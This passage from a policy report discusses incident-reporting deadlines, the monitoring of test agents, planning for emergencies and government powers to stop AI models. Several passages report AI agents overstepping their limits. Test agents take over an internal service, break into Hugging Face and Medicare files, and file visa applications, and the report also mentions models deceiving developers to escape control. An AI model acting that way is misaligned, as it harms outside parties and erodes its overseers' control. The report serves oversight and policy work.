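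On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without Australia's agreement. Governments have good reasons to fix a system before announcing its weakness. But secrecy also denies other agencies an early warning, and a government that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to keep the secret longer.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

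The European Union, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

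In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a stricter rule for the United States. A developer would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response to contain it. Ortega points out that nuclear operators must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and that laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically modified organism.

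The table below shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had applied. For Hugging Face, it gives due dates counted from both the day OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service and the day OpenAI connected those agents to the attack.

| Deadline after discovery | Hugging Face, from 5 July | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare, from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ortega) | 6 July | 21 July | 13 August |
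| 72 hours (New York) | 8 July | 23 July | 15 August |
| 5 days (EU code) | 10 July | 25 July | 17 August |
| 15 days (California) | 20 July | 4 August | 27 August |

In the Medicare case, even a 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and Ortega's deadline by four. No deadline would have shortened the first 54 days of delay, because the countdown wouldn't have started until OpenAI noticed the break-in.

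In the Hugging Face case, the date a reporting deadline runs from matters more than its length. If it runs from 20 July, the shortest deadline expires on the day OpenAI told the public anyway. If it runs from 5 July, every deadline except the 15-day one would have required a report before the attack. But OpenAI had harmed no outsider by 5 July, so the earlier date would apply only if the rule counted near misses as incidents.

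Ortega argues for counting near misses as incidents. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a document arguing that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security, and any event that weakened a claim in the document would be an incident. Nuclear operators already report near misses. In 2024, one notified the US regulator after a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. If OpenAI had claimed in such a document that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report an incident on 27 May.

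The actual laws are much narrower. Most categories in California's definition require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face case fits that category, but the Medicare break-in would probably not qualify. New York based the final version of its law largely on California's. Neither law requires companies to notify foreign governments, so a report to California might not have reached the Australian government.

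An EU duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the main requirements for those systems begin.

Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, but the Medicare agent was internal, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega says a similar document could cover internal use, and these incidents suggest that it should. He also leaves open how hard companies should have to look for incidents, which is the main question in the Medicare case.

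### A deadline for looking

A duty to monitor agents would address late discovery. If developers had to check every test within seven days for unauthorised access to outside systems, and report anything they found within 24 hours, OpenAI would have had to find the Medicare break-in by 26 June and report it by 27 June, 75 days before it did.

Detecting break-ins is probably feasible for some incidents. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had switched them off for the tests. The company made this assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. Detecting a subtle break-in among ordinary web searches is harder.

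The volume of tests is also a problem. OpenAI's review in August covered billions of runs. If software checked two billion runs and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 2,000 false alarms, which would take one analyst about a year to review at an hour each. A company could filter the alarms before reporting, but filtering takes time and gives the company a chance to dismiss something embarrassing. A reasonable compromise would be to report access to an outsider's private system at once and send minor anomalies in a weekly summary.

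OpenAI has since changed its practice. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised immediate notice and more monitoring during training, and said the company was reviewing tests going back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

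Australia seems likely to adopt time-bound reporting. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which included a reporting deadline and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. It had not yet decided the length of the reporting period. UA.News reports that the government will also consider requiring safety controls throughout development, which would cover internal models like the one that opened the Medicare files.

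A company that finds its own mistake may stay quiet unless it is protected from penalties. That protection should cover a failure to prevent the accident more readily than a failure to report it. Otherwise, a developer could wait 29 days and still escape punishment. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, since its agent broke no current Australian law.

### Planning around abilities instead of predictions

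A government that receives a report within 24 hours still needs someone who can use it. Most governments rank threats by probability and harm, then write plans for the highest-ranked ones. Mengesha and colleagues propose *capability-based planning*, in which governments identify abilities that would help in many crises. Defence planners have used this approach for decades.

They start with a deliberately varied set of scenarios. For each scenario and ability, they ask whether the ability is needed, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it might cause. The officials in charge then apply a decision rule, such as choosing the abilities that help in the most scenarios.

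Here is a small invented example, with four scenarios and a government that can afford two of four abilities.

| Ability | Test agents attack a company | A model copies itself to rented servers | Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | AI helps someone make a virus | Scenarios helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty officer who takes reports at any hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| A team that can trace an attack to a particular model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
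| Legal power to isolate a data centre | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| A reserve of candidate vaccines | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |

A government that wants help in the most cases would choose the duty officer and the tracing team. One that mainly fears the virus would choose the vaccines instead of the tracing team, because no other option in the table does what vaccines do. Both would choose the duty officer, so they could hire one without first agreeing on which crisis is most likely. A duty officer would also have helped in September, when OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half and the agency then waited until after the weekend.

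The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues had similar results. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could decisively change the outcome. Mobilising institutions met that standard in about 1 of the 28 scenarios (4%), and containing deployed models in about 9 (32%). Coordination is therefore a sensible first investment, but it may not change the outcome if officials have no means of stopping the crisis. These ratings are rough, like the pilot's other results.

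The method's biggest limitation, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, is that it identifies what a government should have ready but not when to use it. The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that US officials wrote in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities.

Other organisations have planned for particular kinds of AI emergency in more detail. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that the government needed an AI incident-reporting system like those in aviation and medicine. In September 2025 it published *Preparing for AI Security Incidents*, on how to respond to such incidents. A month later RAND outlined how to respond to a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developers' control and they can't easily regain it.

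Mengesha and colleagues object that such plans each examine only one class of threat. That criticism is fair for a government deciding what to buy across all its departments, but an officer dealing with escaped agents needs the detailed plan more than a ranking of abilities. Governments could use the broad method to decide which teams to have, and the specific plans to tell those teams what to do in the first hour.

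Both kinds of plan need testing. In June 2024 CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with companies, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information voluntarily. So the United States had a procedure before the Hugging Face attack, but it relied on a company to recognise an incident and choose to report it. A cheaper test would be to send a realistic notice to each agency's public inbox on a Thursday night and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

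### Who can order a model to stop

The company that runs an AI model can usually stop it fastest, but even a willing company may need more than a week to stop every copy. OpenAI started removing its agents' access early on 20 July and blocked the test that day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. A government that ordered the model stopped on 20 July would therefore have waited nine days for full compliance.

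Governments have some legal powers to force a company to act, but lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes.

| Who | What the law allows | Main obstacle in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Aimed at models on the EU market, not internal tests |
| British ministers, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Make emergency regulations, which could cover a data centre or network | Existing laws must be insufficient, and nobody has tried this on AI |
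| Australian ministers, under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Direct the owner of critical infrastructure, including some data centres, to respond to a cyberattack | Covers infrastructure in Australia |
| US president, under the Communications Act of 1934 | Close or take over wire communications | Requires war or the threat of war |
| CISA | Order civilian federal agencies to protect or disconnect their own systems | No such power over private companies |

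These laws would have been of little use on 20 July. The US government could have asked OpenAI to stop, sought a court order, or tried to apply laws written for defence production or foreign economic threats. A court can sometimes act within hours, but government lawyers would first have had to identify the company and explain which law it was breaking. Australia could take its own portal offline, as many governments did with theirs during the PHP emergency in October, but it had no obvious way to compel a company in San Francisco to switch off a model there.

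A cloud provider can sometimes act sooner than a government, because its contract usually lets it suspend a customer who is attacking others. Suspension doesn't help much when the agents' developer owns the computers they run on, or when the agents have spread across several providers. A provider may also hesitate if it could owe damages for a mistaken shutdown. A law could protect providers that act in good faith on a request from a named agency.

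Ortega cites an example of how fast a government can stop an industry when it has the authority. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Controllers already had radio contact with pilots and the authority to instruct them. By contrast, the partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 started about 56 hours after the accident. No AI regulator has a system comparable to air traffic control, with a current list of running models and a direct line to the people who can stop them.

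### The US task force and the channel to China

In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent foreign adversaries from misusing their technology, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site relaying The Washington Post. The administration can therefore act before Congress writes a dedicated law, but a restriction that relies on voluntary compliance might fail if a company refuses.

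On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Among other tasks, it will review how agencies learn of AI break-ins and recommend how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force has 120 days to report, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the count started on the day of the announcement.

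The task force held its first meeting in mid-October. It asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models and accountability for them, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). This instruction can take effect sooner than a new law, but so far companies have promised only voluntary cooperation.

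Clayton has said the task force may recommend mandatory reporting. He cited the discovery that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He also said a developer is responsible for what its product does. That makes clear whom officials should contact, but it won't shorten the response if months pass before anyone finds out what the agents did.

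An agent from one country could also break into another country's systems and lead the second country's government to suspect a deliberate attack. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an American company's test agents entered a Chinese power company's network, the United States could use the channel to tell China that the break-in was an accident and that the American company was shutting the agents down.

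The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could start a war. But a government has to know about an accident before it can report it. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government would have had nothing useful to report for the first nine days, and an honest denial during that time would later have looked like a lie.

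An urgent call also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Governments can reduce the risk of an unanswered call by having their technical staff talk regularly, so that contact in a crisis doesn't depend on whether the leaders are on good terms.

### Standing emergency powers

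The best argument for a standing power to stop AI systems is that, without one, officials would have to find a legal basis during an attack. If agents can do most of their work in 13 hours, even a well-prepared court application might come too late. A power that specified the official, the trigger and the company's contact in advance could cut authorisation to less than an hour. It would also let a willing company switch off a service without breaking its contracts.

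A mistaken order usually does more harm if it withdraws a public service than if it pauses an internal test. The comparison of costs is the same as for disconnecting a website. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing an internal test for a week costs $1 million and would prevent a break-in that costs $50 million. A 2% chance of the break-in would justify the pause. If withdrawing a public model would cost $100 million because hospitals and banks rely on it, no probability of the same break-in would justify withdrawing it, but a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack on the power grid would.

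A mistaken order could easily make a crisis worse. During the outages in November, officials took days to agree that there had been no attack. If someone had blamed AI agents on the first evening and shut down a major cloud service, many more hospitals and airports might have lost systems that were still working.

Governments could also abuse the power. A president might claim an emergency to punish an AI company that refused a contract or to help its competitor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives companies reason to fear that officials will use security powers as leverage. Shortly before an election, a ruling party could switch off a service that its critics use.

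An expiry date on emergency powers limits the damage they can do only if someone other than the person using them decides whether to renew them. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto and end it. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

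A government could start with a narrow power to pause internal AI tests or isolate particular computers when there is evidence of unauthorised access to an outside system. A senior technical official could issue a 72-hour order, and a judge would have to approve any extension. OpenAI's shutdown took nine days, so extensions would often be necessary, but the court would have more evidence by then. Stopping a widely used model or network service should require a cabinet-level decision unless lives are in immediate danger.

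Later review could discourage mistakes and abuse. The official would have to record the evidence available at the time, and an independent body would publish its findings once disclosure was safe. Compensation for needless shutdowns would make companies more willing to comply and officials more careful. If it came from the agency's own budget, though, it might make officials too careful, so the money should probably come from a separate fund.
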